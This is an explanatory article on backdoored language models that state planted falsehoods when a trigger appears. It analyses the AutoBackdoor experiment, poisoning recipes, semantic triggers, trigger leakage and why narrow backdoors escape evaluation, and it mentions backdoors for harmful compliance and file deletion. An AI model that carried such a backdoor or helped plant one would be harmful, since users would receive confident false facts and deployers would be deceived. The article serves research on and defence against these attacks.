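# Hallucination injection: backdoors that make language models state false facts with confidence

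## What is an injected hallucination?

Hallucination injection is an attack in which someone makes a language model state one chosen falsehood as fact whenever its input contains a particular word, phrase or subject. The model answers normally the rest of the time. Suppose a user asks such a model for the capital of Peru and the year the Berlin Wall fell, and it answers both correctly. The user then asks which companies lead the field of artificial intelligence, and the model lists McDonald's among several well-known laboratories, in the same even tone as its other answers. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) named the attack in *AutoBackdoor* and used McDonald's as their test case.

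An injected hallucination is the planted claim. Li and colleagues describe such claims as "confident but counterfactual". "Counterfactual" here means contrary to fact, not what would have happened under different circumstances, as in philosophy and statistics. "Confident" means that the claim is worded without hedges such as "possibly", regardless of how certain the model is by any internal measure.

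### Where a model's facts come from

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, used to compute a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. To write an answer, software picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The random pick is called sampling, and because of it the same question can get a different answer each time.

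Developers set a model's weights in stages. During pretraining, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, and the training procedure adjusts the weights when the model's predictions are wrong. Most of what the model can state about the world comes from this stage. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller dataset, such as questions paired with good answers. Neither stage produces a list of facts that an inspector could check for false entries.

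Fine-tuning can leave the original weights unchanged and store the changes in an adapter, a small file that a user adds to an existing model to specialise it. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). In place of a weight matrix W, the adapted model uses W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin side of B and A is 8, the adapter stores 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 per cent of the nearly 16.8 million in W.

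Models also get facts wrong without any attacker. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has seen someone's birthday once or never in its training text has little basis for choosing the right date over the other 364. Kalai and colleagues derive a rough lower bound on the resulting errors. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Later training often fails to stop this guessing, because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one in ten chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points more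 on average than "I don't know".

Such errors are ordinary hallucinations, false statements that a model makes up without anyone having planted them. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) adds that a false continuation can become more probable than the true one when the true one appears rarely or in inconsistent forms in the training text. AAP's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* describes hallucinations as less common than before, though the report itself finds that current systems sometimes give false information.

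### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained or edited into a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Li and colleagues define it as F′(x) ≈ y and F′(x̃) → y*, where F′ is the backdoored model, x is an ordinary input with proper answer y, x̃ is an input containing the trigger, and y* is the output the attacker wants. The first condition excludes a model that is broken and produces y* for every input. The idea predates today's language models, and *You Are the Trigger* (2026) traces it to work by Geigel in 2013, which hid a malicious behaviour in the weights of a neural network.

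The usual way to install a backdoor is data poisoning, which means placing chosen examples or documents in the training data to change what the model learns. For example, in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) fine-tunes a small model on questions about capital cities in which the user also suggests an answer, often a wrong one, and the model learns to give the right capital regardless. But in a fraction of the examples, Khilar puts a short, odd phrase before the question and changes the target answer to agree with the user. After training, the model corrects a user who suggests Quito as the capital of Peru, but agrees with the user if the phrase comes before the question.

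That is a triggered falsehood, but the user supplies its content, whereas in an injected hallucination the attacker chooses the content beforehand. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) plants eight backdoors in each of four models. In one, a clear example of an injected hallucination, an uncommon English word in the input makes the model claim that the moon is made of green cheese and orbits the earth twice a day. Several of the other seven have nothing to do with facts, such as one that makes the model produce an instruction to delete the user's files.

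Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, distinguish triggers made of specific tokens from those that depend on the input's meaning. During pretraining, the makers of the language model Gaperon-8B planted a harmless trigger of the first kind, a nine-token Latin phrase that switches the model's output from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies how the phrase does this. The second kind, called a semantic trigger, is ordinary language or a subject, such as any question about AI companies. *You Are the Trigger* mentions more unusual triggers, including several short strings scattered through a conversation and the act of fine-tuning the model.

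The semantic trigger is the main concern for planted facts because victims activate it themselves when they ask about the subject. A code word does nothing until someone gets it into the victim's prompt.

### Measuring a backdoor

Researchers mostly report two numbers. The first, attack success rate (ASR), is the share of test inputs containing the trigger on which the attack has its intended effect. If a tester puts 50 triggered questions to a model and the false claim appears in 46 answers, the ASR is 92 per cent. Li and colleagues also used 50 test prompts. With a sample that small, 46 successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 81 to 97 per cent.

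The "intended effect" differs from study to study. Khilar counts answers that agree with the user's wrong suggestion. Li and colleagues use a keyword search to count answers that mention the target company, and a second language model to judge unclear cases. Two attacks with an ASR of 95 per cent may therefore have had rather different effects.

Clean performance is how well the backdoored model does on inputs without the trigger. If the original model gets 880 of 1,000 ordinary questions right and the backdoored one gets 876, clean performance has fallen from 88.0 to 87.6 per cent, a loss no user would notice. Studies measure this in different ways too. Khilar uses the share of correct answers on the capital-city task, Das and colleagues use a standard multiple-choice examination called MMLU, and Li and colleagues have GPT-4 mark answers to general questions from 1 to 10. Khilar wants both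 numbers because an attack that ruins clean performance is of little use, since the model's owner would notice.

Even together, the ASR and a general examination can't show whether the false claim depends on the trigger. Suppose the claim appears in 90 of 100 answers to triggered questions, and the tester then deletes the trigger from the same questions. If the claim still appears in 88 answers, the model has learned a falsehood that it repeats with or without the trigger. If it appears in only 3, the model has a backdoor. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* builds its clean inputs this way, removing the trigger from each of 100 attacked prompts so that the two sets match in topic and phrasing. The comparison is harder to make with a semantic trigger, such as a mention of AI companies, because removing it changes what the question is about. Das and colleagues define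 a trigger-free version only for their token triggers.

### One false claim, four causes

There are four reasons a model might falsely state that Dunmarrow Mills, an invented flour company, makes batteries.

| Cause | Who can bring it about | Who sees it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hallucination | Nobody in particular | Anyone who asks, on some tries and not others | The tendency stays until the developer improves the model; a single error may be gone on the next try |
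| Falsehood trained in without a trigger | Anyone whose text gets into the training data, by accident or design, or who can alter the weights | Everyone who asks about the company | As long as those weights are in use |
| Triggered falsehood | Someone with control over training data, the weights or an adapter | Only people whose input contains the trigger | As long as those weights or that adapter are in use |
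| False text supplied while the model runs | Whoever writes the web page, document or prompt | People whose question brings up that text | Until the text leaves the search results or the conversation |

An ordinary hallucination can be recognized by its inconsistency. Asked repeatedly what Dunmarrow makes, the model answers batteries, then paint, then garden tools, because it has almost no information about the company. If the model has been trained on a falsehood without a trigger, it gives the same wrong answer each time. This can happen without an attacker, for example if a hundred websites have copied a mistaken trade listing.

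In the cleanest triggered case, the model answers "flour" when someone asks what Dunmarrow makes, but includes Dunmarrow when someone asks for the leading battery suppliers. Only a person who asked both questions would notice the contradiction. Das and colleagues point out that the attacker may be the model's builder, who has full control over the training, and that users of model-sharing sites can see little about where a model came from.

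False text supplied at run time does not change a model's weights. Many assistants search the web or a set of documents and place what they find in the model's input before it answers, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) describes how, in February 2025, Google's AI Overview presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact, although nobody had tampered with the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, calls the power to change such outside material "resource control" and distinguishes it from control over training data and control over the model itself. Taking down a web page ends the run-time falsehood but does not remove a claim stored in the weights, which is present in every copy of the model. The taxonomy also cites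 research in which backdoors survived further fine-tuning by later users.

Triggered and untriggered falsehoods are harder to separate than the table suggests. Any error about Dunmarrow surfaces only when Dunmarrow or its business comes up, so one could argue that every false fact has its subject as a trigger. One way to tell them apart is to check whether the model repeats the claim in different contexts. A model that has learned unconditionally that Dunmarrow makes batteries should say so when answering a direct question, writing a company history or listing suppliers. A model with a backdoor makes the false claim in some contexts and gives the truth in others. NIST's vocabulary does not settle the distinction, since Vassilev and colleagues also use "targeted poisoning" for attacks activated by a particular trigger word. A study cannot distinguish the two cases if all its questions contain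 the trigger.

### Why a narrow error escapes notice

Suppose an assistant answers 100,000 questions a day, 200 of them about battery suppliers, and the backdoor works on 90 per cent of those 200. The assistant then gives 180 false answers, or 0.18 per cent of the day's output. If a buyer tests the model on 1,000 questions and it gets 88 per cent right, that score has a standard error of about one percentage point from the choice of questions alone. The backdoor's effect would fall within that margin even if the test covered batteries, which it probably does not. By contrast, a general five-point drop in accuracy would add 5,000 wrong answers a day across all subjects, and many of them would reach people who know the right answer.

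An individual reader also gets little warning, because a fluent false sentence has neither the clumsy grammar nor the irrelevance that might raise suspicion. Shao argues that fluency and an authoritative tone encourage people to trust AI output, but grants that this effect still needs testing. There is firmer evidence that people leave errors uncorrected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort or when they thought well of AI. The task was data annotation and involved no backdoor, so the result concerns readers' general habits.

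Kalai and colleagues note that inconsistent answers to related questions can expose a hallucination, as in the example of the three birthdays. A well-planted claim should stay the same each time, so a user who repeats the question to check the answer may become more confident in it. A user who does recognise the claim as false will most likely assume it is an ordinary hallucination and think no more about it.

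## What did the experiment that named the attack show?

Li and colleagues built AutoBackdoor to find out how much of a backdoor attack an AI agent could carry out by itself. An agent here is a language model that works through a task in several steps, uses tools and checks its own output. One of the experiment's three main tasks, called "Hallucination Injection", was to make models claim that McDonald's is a famous AI company. The other two were slanted product recommendations and inflated peer reviews. Li and colleagues also tried to remove the backdoors afterwards. With 50 poisoned examples, at least 90 per cent of triggered questions counted as successes in Llama and Mistral, two of the three models they attacked. In Qwen, the rate was only 63 per cent even with 200 examples.

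### How the agent planted the claim

The agent started from a subject (AI companies) and a target (McDonald's), and chose a phrase that people would naturally use when asking about the subject. It then wrote questions containing the phrase and answers mentioning McDonald's, and revised or replaced any pair that sounded forced or lacked the phrase or the name. Finally, it fine-tuned the model on these pairs. Attackers could already do all of this by hand, but now a person only needs to supply the subject and the target.

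Li and colleagues mixed the poisoned pairs with 1,000 ordinary ones from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers. They tried 10, 50, 100 and 200 poisoned pairs and labelled these amounts 1, 5, 10 and 20 per cent. Those are percentages of the clean pairs alone, and 200 poisoned pairs are about 17 per cent of the whole training set of 1,200. The number of clean pairs was always 1,000, so the experiment can't show whether 50 poisoned pairs would still be enough in a set of 100,000.

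The three models were Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters (weights), and Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5, with about 7 billion each. All three date from 2024 and are small compared with commercial assistants.

The attack was quick and cheap. With 100 poisoned pairs and Llama as the target model, the agent took just under 4 minutes to choose a trigger and 12 minutes to write and check the examples. Fine-tuning took another 5.5 minutes. Li and colleagues put the cost at about 2 cents for the agent's calls to a commercial model and 30 cents for the rented processor. These figures exclude any cost of getting people to use the poisoned model.

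### How often it worked

The table gives the ASR for the McDonald's claim.

| Model | 10 poisoned pairs | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 25% | 90% | 95% | 98% |
| Mistral | 61% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 13% | 23% | 44% | 63% |

In their abstract, Li and colleagues report success rates above 90 per cent from a small number of poisoned samples, and they list Qwen among the models. For the McDonald's claim, this result holds only for Llama and Mistral.

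Each rate comes from about 50 test questions, so it is a rough estimate. A success rate p on n questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For Qwen with 100 poisoned pairs, this is √(0.44 × 0.56/50), or about 7 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 58 per cent. The formula fails for Mistral's 100 per cent because it gives an error of zero, yet a model with a true rate of 94 per cent would still produce 50 successes out of 50 about one time in 22. But the 56-point gap between Mistral and Qwen at 100 pairs is far too large to be chance.

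Some of the reported percentages don't fit a single round of 50 questions, where each success adds 2 points and the result must be an even whole number. Li and colleagues report 25.49, 60.78 and 90.20 per cent, which match 13, 31 and 46 successes out of 51. Other figures, such as 43.73 and 95.33, fit neither 50 nor 51 questions. They might be averages over several rounds, but Li and colleagues don't report the number of rounds or any measure of spread with the results.

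Repeating the whole procedure could also change the outcome. In their main experiments on Llama with 200 poisoned samples, Li and colleagues report 98.3 per cent for the McDonald's claim and 96.3 per cent for recommendations. In an appendix that compares three kinds of agent, they report 91.4 per cent for the same model, number of samples and kind of agent, but do not say which task this figure refers to.

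In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had an AI system edit the weights of small models directly, so that a single symbol made a model label favourable reviews as negative. They ran each setting three times and found that results could vary considerably between runs. In one setting, where they tested the backdoor on a different kind of review from the one used to build it, the attack success rate averaged 91 per cent, with a standard deviation of nearly 14 points.

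### Natural triggers against hand-made ones

Li and colleagues compared the agent's trigger with four human-designed ones. Two of these put an odd invented word in the question, one at a random place and the other at a fixed place. The third, based on an attack called Virtual Prompt Injection (VPI), adds a short phrase before the question. The fourth scatters several markers through the question. These were the results with 100 poisoned pairs.

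| Trigger | ASR, Llama | ASR, Mistral | ASR, Qwen | Clean performance (out of 10) | Naturalness of the question (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd word, random place | 97% | 96% | 53% | 6.80–6.83 | 2.0 |
| Odd word, fixed place | 100% | 100% | 88% | 6.83–6.84 | 2.0 |
| Added phrase (VPI) | 100% | 100% | 47% | 6.82–6.85 | 3.3 |
| Several markers | 99% | 96% | 49% | 6.85–6.87 | 3.4 |
| AutoBackdoor | 95% | 100% | 44% | 7.11–7.15 | 5.0 |

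Li and colleagues write that AutoBackdoor outperformed the VPI and several-marker triggers on Qwen at this setting, but in their figures it scored 3 and 5 points below them. The standard error of a difference between two such rates is about 10 points, so the data don't support a ranking. Across all twelve combinations of model and amount of poison, AutoBackdoor had the lowest ASR of the five in six cases and the outright highest in one, which suggests that the natural trigger was, if anything, a bit less reliable.

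AutoBackdoor's claimed advantage is stealth. GPT-4 rated how natural each triggered question looked, on a scale that Li and colleagues call the "Suspicious Score", where a high score means the question looks innocent. AutoBackdoor scored 5 out of 5 every time. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the false answers fit the questions well, but they instructed GPT-4 to judge the question alone and ignore the answer. The score therefore shows only that the triggered questions look like ordinary questions about AI companies. This matters to someone searching training data for strange phrases, but the score doesn't measure how suspicious a reader would find the claim about McDonald's.

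The comparison also may not have included AutoBackdoor's closest rival. Das and colleagues describe VPI as the leading attack with a semantic trigger, in which the model gives the attacker's chosen output when a question concerns a topic the attacker picked. But in the VPI examples that Li and colleagues print, a fixed phrase comes before the question. Without that phrase, a VPI question would presumably have looked as natural as AutoBackdoor's.

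The clean-performance scores are GPT-4's ratings of answers to the opening questions of MT-Bench, a general chatbot test. AutoBackdoor's models scored between 7.10 and 7.16 in all twelve combinations, while the models with hand-made triggers scored between 6.78 and 6.92. (Li and colleagues give AutoBackdoor's lowest score as 7.14, which is slightly too high.) The agent's examples may have done less damage to the model than the awkward hand-made ones. It is unclear how much damage there was, if any, because the hallucination results include no scores for the same models before poisoning. Li and colleagues also cite these scores as evidence that the false answers were fluent, but the scores come from ordinary questions with no trigger.

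### What counted as a success

The keyword search looked for "McDonald's". If an answer was garbled or off-topic, the second model decided whether the name appeared in a natural and meaningful context. This check keeps gibberish from counting as a success, which is useful after a defence has damaged the model.

Neither step checks that the answer calls McDonald's an AI company. An answer would count as a success if it said, truthfully, that AI companies sell ordering systems to restaurant chains such as McDonald's, or if it explained that McDonald's is not an AI company.

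Such cases were probably rare. An unpoisoned model is unlikely to mention McDonald's when someone asks about AI companies, and the sample answers that Li and colleagues print are plainly false. In one, the model writes that "Top AI companies like McDonald's drive global innovation". In another, a model with a hand-made trigger writes that McDonald's has developed AI tools for medical diagnosis. But these examples were selected, and nobody counted how many of the other answers made a false claim.

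Li and colleagues compared the poisoned model with an unpoisoned one only for recommendations, where the unpoisoned model already named the target company in 26 to 36 per cent of its answers. They did not report the same baseline for the 50 McDonald's questions, but it should be close to zero. Almost every appearance of the McDonald's claim must therefore come from the attack, which would be harder to establish with a plausible claim. But few readers would believe a claim this absurd, and the experiment does not show whether a more believable falsehood would be easier or harder to plant.

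Li and colleagues also did not measure confidence, although they describe the aim of the task as producing "highly confident" false statements. Their scoring treats "McDonald's is a leading AI company" and "some might include McDonald's" the same. They could have counted hedging words, asked the model to rate its confidence, or looked at the probabilities it assigned to its own words.

The ASR also doesn't show that the model believed the claim, because the test scores only one answer to each question. Nobody asked the model a follow-up question about McDonald's research laboratories or challenged its answer by pointing out that McDonald's is a fast-food chain. A model that had only learned to put the name in a list would score as well as one that treated the claim as true and could reason from it.

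### Whether the claim stayed within its subject

The appendices describe two sets of test questions, one with the trigger and one from MT-Bench. Neither set was designed to include untriggered questions about McDonald's or about related topics such as software firms or car makers. A model that named McDonald's for any question about companies could therefore have scored as well as one that named it only for AI companies. Khilar avoids this problem by measuring clean accuracy on the same kind of question without the trigger.

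It is also unclear whether the trigger was a subject or only an exact phrase. The agent's instructions required the exact trigger phrase in every poisoned question, and Li and colleagues inserted the designated trigger into the test questions. Someone who asked about "machine-learning firms" instead might or might not have received the false claim. One of the attacks in *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) handles this better. They train models on various titles and descriptions of a politician, then test them with the politician's plain name, which never appears in the training data.

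The hand-made triggers raise the opposite problem. In the examples that Li and colleagues print, the questions containing the odd words and added phrases are also about AI companies, so a model could have learned to respond to the subject and ignore the odd word. On Qwen the odd word clearly had an effect, because with 100 poisoned pairs the fixed-place version reached 88 per cent and AutoBackdoor only 44. On Llama and Mistral all five rates are so close to 100 per cent that one can't tell whether it had an effect. Asking the same questions without the odd word would have shown whether the models were responding to it.

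Liu and colleagues make a similar criticism in their survey of earlier attacks, where they classify AutoBackdoor as reporting clean behaviour without testing inputs that resemble the trigger. In their own experiment, such a test revealed leakage that ASR alone would have missed. Their AI system's first edits had an ASR of 67 to 90 per cent, but errors rose by 25 to 55 percentage points on the worst-affected of the inputs that only resembled the trigger. After several revisions, the leakage fell below 4 points and the ASR rose to at least 98 per cent. Their backdoor changed a one-word verdict on a review, so the figures don't carry over to false facts, but a false claim about a company could leak in the same way.

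Other researchers now routinely report leakage. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), a study of backdoors in AI agents, defines a leakage rate as the fraction of trigger-free test cases in which the attacker's chosen output still appears. For AutoBackdoor, a tester could ask 50 questions about car makers, banks and restaurant chains and count how often the model called McDonald's an AI company. Searching only for the name would produce false positives, because a correct answer about restaurant chains could mention McDonald's.

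This kind of test is easier when the trigger is precisely defined. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), which concerns backdoors that steal information, the backdoor activates only when a question contains every word in a set of one to five ordinary technical terms. A tester who knows the set can leave out one term and check whether the backdoor stays inactive. "Questions about AI companies" is a less precise trigger, because it is unclear whether it includes questions about chip makers or about universities with AI departments.

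Hughes and colleagues provide the most complete example of a better experiment. They fine-tuned roughly 800 backdoored models, with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, and for each configuration they trained a matching control model on the same data without the poisoned examples. They measured ASR with and without the trigger. In one attack, the trigger is the subject of the question, as in AutoBackdoor, and the model turns hostile whenever it is asked about a certain famous person. The training data pair the hostile answers with neutral answers to matched questions on other subjects, so that the model learns to be hostile only about that person. The judge counts only answers that discuss the person.

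The planted behaviour there is a hostile tone rather than a specific false fact, but the design would suit the McDonald's claim well. The training data would then need correct answers about other kinds of company. Li and colleagues drew their 1,000 clean pairs at random from a general collection, so probably few of them were related to the subject. Hughes and colleagues also found that some backdoored models' scores on truthfulness tests changed a lot. An overall score for answer quality, like the one Li and colleagues used, could miss such a change.

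None of these later papers repeats the McDonald's experiment. AutoBackdoor first appeared in November 2025, and Liu and colleagues list it as published in the 2026 *Findings* of EMNLP, a major conference on language processing.

### Medicine, finance and GPT-4o

Li and colleagues also tried the method on subjects where a false answer could do more harm. For "medical misinformation", they report an ASR of 86.5 per cent with 100 poisoned samples and 98.2 per cent with 200. With 200 samples, they report 97.9 per cent for "financial fraud" and 98.7 per cent for "political bias".

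Li and colleagues report these results in one paragraph and a few lines of a table. They do not identify the false medical claim, the fraud, the triggers or the model, and they do not give clean-performance scores or explain what counted as a success. Medical misinformation could mean a dangerous dose or just the name of a useless vitamin in an otherwise sensible answer. If they scored the answers as they did for McDonald's, any answer containing the name would have counted as a success. The number of test questions is also unclear, since a single round of 50 can't produce 86.5 per cent. At most, the figures suggest that the agent can write effective poisoned examples about medicine and finance as well as about AI companies. They don't show how often a patient or an investor would receive harmful advice.

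The remaining extension tested commercial models. OpenAI has let customers fine-tune GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini by uploading examples, without giving them access to the weights. Li and colleagues uploaded their poisoned data through this service by hand. GPT-4o-mini reached an ASR of 47 per cent with 10 poisoned samples and 98 per cent with 100, and GPT-4o reached 99.85 per cent with 200. (A score of 99.85 per cent requires more than 600 scored answers, so this test must have been larger than the others.) An attacker therefore doesn't need access to a model's weights to plant a backdoor in it. This fine-tuning creates a separate version for the paying customer and leaves everyone else's GPT-4o unchanged, so the attacker would still have to get other people to use that version.

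The GPT-4o tests used the recommendation task, in which the model favours a certain brand. Li and colleagues report no test of the McDonald's claim on either commercial model. Success at one task does not guarantee success at the other. On Qwen, 100 poisoned samples produced the slanted recommendation 82 per cent of the time but the false claim about AI companies only 44 per cent of the time.

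## How can a model be wrong about one subject and normal on the rest?

Language models learn many conditional habits in ordinary training. They answer in French when the question is in French and write code when someone asks for code, although nobody programs either habit. A backdoor is another conditional habit. The poisoned examples pair the trigger with the false claim, the clean examples contain neither, and a model fits both sets best by making the claim only when the trigger is present.

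### What the training procedure minimises

Fine-tuning works by reducing a number called the loss. For a single example the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the target answer. It is close to 0 if the model finds that answer almost certain, 0.69 if p is 50 per cent and 4.6 if p is 1 per cent. The training procedure changes the weights in many small steps to bring the total down. Li and colleagues give the total for a backdoor attack as

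L = Σ −ln p(y | x) + λ Σ −ln p(y* | x̃)

The left-hand sum is the clean loss over ordinary questions x with proper answers y. The right-hand sum is the poisoned loss over questions x̃ that contain the trigger and have the attacker's answer y*. The factor λ sets how heavily the poisoned examples count. An attacker who only supplies data can't choose λ, but including every poisoned example twice has the same effect on the total as doubling λ. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) uses the simplest version, in which every example counts equally.

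The clean loss keeps ordinary answers from changing much. Suppose a training step makes the model more likely to name Dunmarrow Mills, the invented flour company, in every list of companies. The step lowers the poisoned loss, but it raises the clean loss if any clean example asks for a list of companies, so later steps will undo part of it. A change that affects answers only when the trigger is present lowers the poisoned loss without raising the clean loss, so training does not reverse it. The clean loss protects only answers to questions that resemble the clean examples. If those are all recipes and poems, they do little to keep Dunmarrow out of an answer about car makers.

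### A worked example

Let z be the log-odds that a model states the false claim, which means ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is now the probability of the claim. A value of 0 means even odds, and each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns z back into a probability. Suppose the attacker wants the model to name Dunmarrow whenever someone asks about battery suppliers, and training has produced

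z = −6 + 10t

where t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is absent. Without the trigger, z is −6 and the claim appears in about 0.25 per cent of answers, or one in 400. With the trigger, z is +4 and the claim appears in 98 per cent. (The −6 applies to questions that could bring up Dunmarrow at all, such as those about other companies. For the capital of Peru it would be far lower.)

Training arrives at two values of z, not one, because two give a much lower loss. Take 100 clean questions about companies and 100 triggered ones. If the model had to use the same probability for all 200, its best choice would be 50 per cent, and the total loss would be about 139. With z = −6 on the clean questions and z = +4 on the triggered ones, the total is about 2. But if the attacker leaves out the clean questions, the model can fit the triggered ones just as well with z = +4 everywhere, in which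 case it learns to state the falsehood even without the trigger.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, built this contrast into the fine-tuning data for a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests. The data contain equal numbers of harmful requests with the trigger, where the target answer complies, and without it, where the target answer refuses. A model can't fit these data by complying with every harmful request, because it would have a high loss on the half without the trigger.

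### When the trigger overlaps with a common subject

A question can also partly resemble the trigger. The toy model can represent this with values of t between 0 and 1. The claim appears in 1.8 per cent of answers at t = 0.2, 27 per cent at t = 0.5 and 50 per cent at t = 0.6.

Suppose again that the assistant answers 100,000 questions a day, 200 of them about battery suppliers. Another 5,000 mention batteries for some other reason, such as a phone that won't charge. If those 5,000 questions have a t of 0.5, the model names Dunmarrow in about 1,345 of its answers to them, about seven times the 196 answers in which it does so as the attacker intended. If training had separated the two subjects better, so that t was only 0.2, the number of unintended answers would fall to 90.

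Such leakage harms the attacker as well as the public. An answer about a broken phone that mentions a flour company looks strange, and more than a thousand such answers a day will probably lead to complaints. An attacker therefore has a reason to include correct answers to neighbouring questions in the training data.

### Who activates each kind of trigger

*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) points out that backdoor research commonly assumes the attacker and the user are the same person or are working together. That makes sense if the backdoor unlocks something forbidden, but an attacker who types the trigger to receive a planted falsehood deceives nobody. If the trigger is a rare string, the attacker has to get it into the victim's input, for instance inside a document the victim asks the model to summarise. This lets the attacker choose the victims and the moment, and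 the string's rarity makes accidental activation unlikely.

A semantic trigger affects everyone who asks about the chosen subject, and the attacker can't control who they are. The main line of work on such triggers began with *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (Yan, Yadav and colleagues, 2023). In this attack, the model answers questions on the subject as if the user had added an instruction written by the attacker, such as one to describe a politician negatively. It answers all other questions normally. The instruction is "virtual" because it never appears in the input or the training data. The attacker writes answers that follow the instruction, deletes the instruction, and trains the model on the original questions with those answers.

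A backdoor can be made to activate on fewer queries by requiring a combination, such as two ordinary words together or a subject and a code word. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* tested information-stealing backdoors on 5,000 ordinary queries. One-word triggers activated by mistake on 0.8 to 1.2 per cent of them, and triggers of two or more words on at most 0.3 per cent. An error rate of 1 per cent would mean 1,000 accidental activations a day on an assistant that answers 100,000 questions a day. But each extra condition also excludes some of the people the attacker wanted to reach.

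The trigger can also be something other than the wording. Wen and colleagues use the length of the input, so a person can activate the backdoor just by continuing a conversation. In *You Are the Trigger*, the trigger is the sound of one person's voice, which lets an attacker target a named individual.

### A trained phrase can become a broader trigger

The toy model assumes that the language model learns the trigger the attacker intended, but the training data don't guarantee this. Any feature that appears in all the poisoned examples and none of the clean ones would reduce the loss equally well, whether it is the whole phrase, one word of it or its general form.

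Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tested which feature a model learns. Lelle trained adapters, which users often download from strangers, to label messages as harmless or as attempts to hijack an AI system. The clean training set had 546 messages. Each poisoned example cited the same section of the same RFC (a numbered document about internet standards) before a hijacking attempt, and was labeled "benign". Lelle then put 42 phrases before hijacking attempts and counted how often the adapter labeled the attempts harmless. These are the results for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters.

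| Text before the message | 15 poisoned examples | 20 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact trained phrase | 25% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| Other RFCs, with a section number | 16% | 26% | 92% | 96% |
| RFCs without a section number | 11% | 20% | 81% | 90% |
| Sections of other technical standards | 8% | 4% | 20% | 17% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% | 1% | 3% | 3% |

The adapter had learned to react to "RFC" and a number, and the rest of the phrase hardly mattered. On the log-odds scale, the random phrases in the last column are at about −3.5, the other standards at −1.6 and the other RFCs at +3.2. The general form of a citation added about two points, and "RFC" added nearly five more. The trigger also became broader as the backdoor became more reliable. With 20 poisoned examples, other RFCs set off the backdoor half as often as the exact phrase did, and with 50, almost as often.

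The rule was different for other models and phrases. On a small Llama model, an adapter trained on the same phrase reacted to openings that began with the common word "per". Its success rate was 90 per cent for those openings and 5 per cent for others. On the Qwen model, a longer trigger made of everyday words did not spread to any of the other categories. Lelle's backdoor changes a one-word label, so the percentages don't carry over to false facts. But an attacker who trains a model on a phrase about leading AI companies could similarly end up with one that reacts to "leading" or to "companies".

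A tester's choice of near misses can therefore also determine the result. Souly and colleagues report near-trigger accuracy, which is how often the model behaves normally on inputs with a similar-looking but different trigger. It stayed high in their experiments. Lelle's adapter would have scored 83 per cent on such a test if the near misses had cited other standards, but 4 per cent if they had cited other RFCs.

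In speech models, the rate of false activations also depends on the test recordings. In *You Are the Trigger*, the backdoor replaces the transcript of the target's speech with a fixed phrase. In Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, it activated by mistake on 3.8 per cent of clips of other speakers from the same collection as the target's voice. The rate was 19 per cent on one unfamiliar collection and 0.2 per cent on another. Two conventional transcription models had no false activations on the collection where Qwen's rate was 19 per cent.

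### How well a subject works as a boundary

Yan and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether a backdoor about one subject affects answers about others. They replaced 520 of the 52,002 training examples for Alpaca 7B, an early open chatbot, with examples that were negative about OpenAI. The share of negative answers to questions about OpenAI rose from 6 to 72 per cent. They also asked the model 200 similar questions about each of nine other companies. Negative answers rose from 6.2 to 11.5 per cent for DeepMind, the most similar of the nine, and from 1.4 to 2.4 per cent for Google, but did not rise for Toyota.

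With 200 questions, chance could just explain even the rise for DeepMind. But the figure rose for seven of the nine companies and fell for none, with an average change of 1.4 points, so a small leak is likely. When the planted behaviour was a fixed line of code in answers to Python questions, the line appeared in 39.6 per cent of Python answers and 3 per cent of answers about Java, another programming language.

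These boundaries are fairly sharp, considering that Yan and colleagues added no examples to protect the neighbouring subjects. The large and varied clean set is probably much of the reason. AutoBackdoor's clean set was about a fiftieth of the size, so its McDonald's claim may have had a less sharp boundary.

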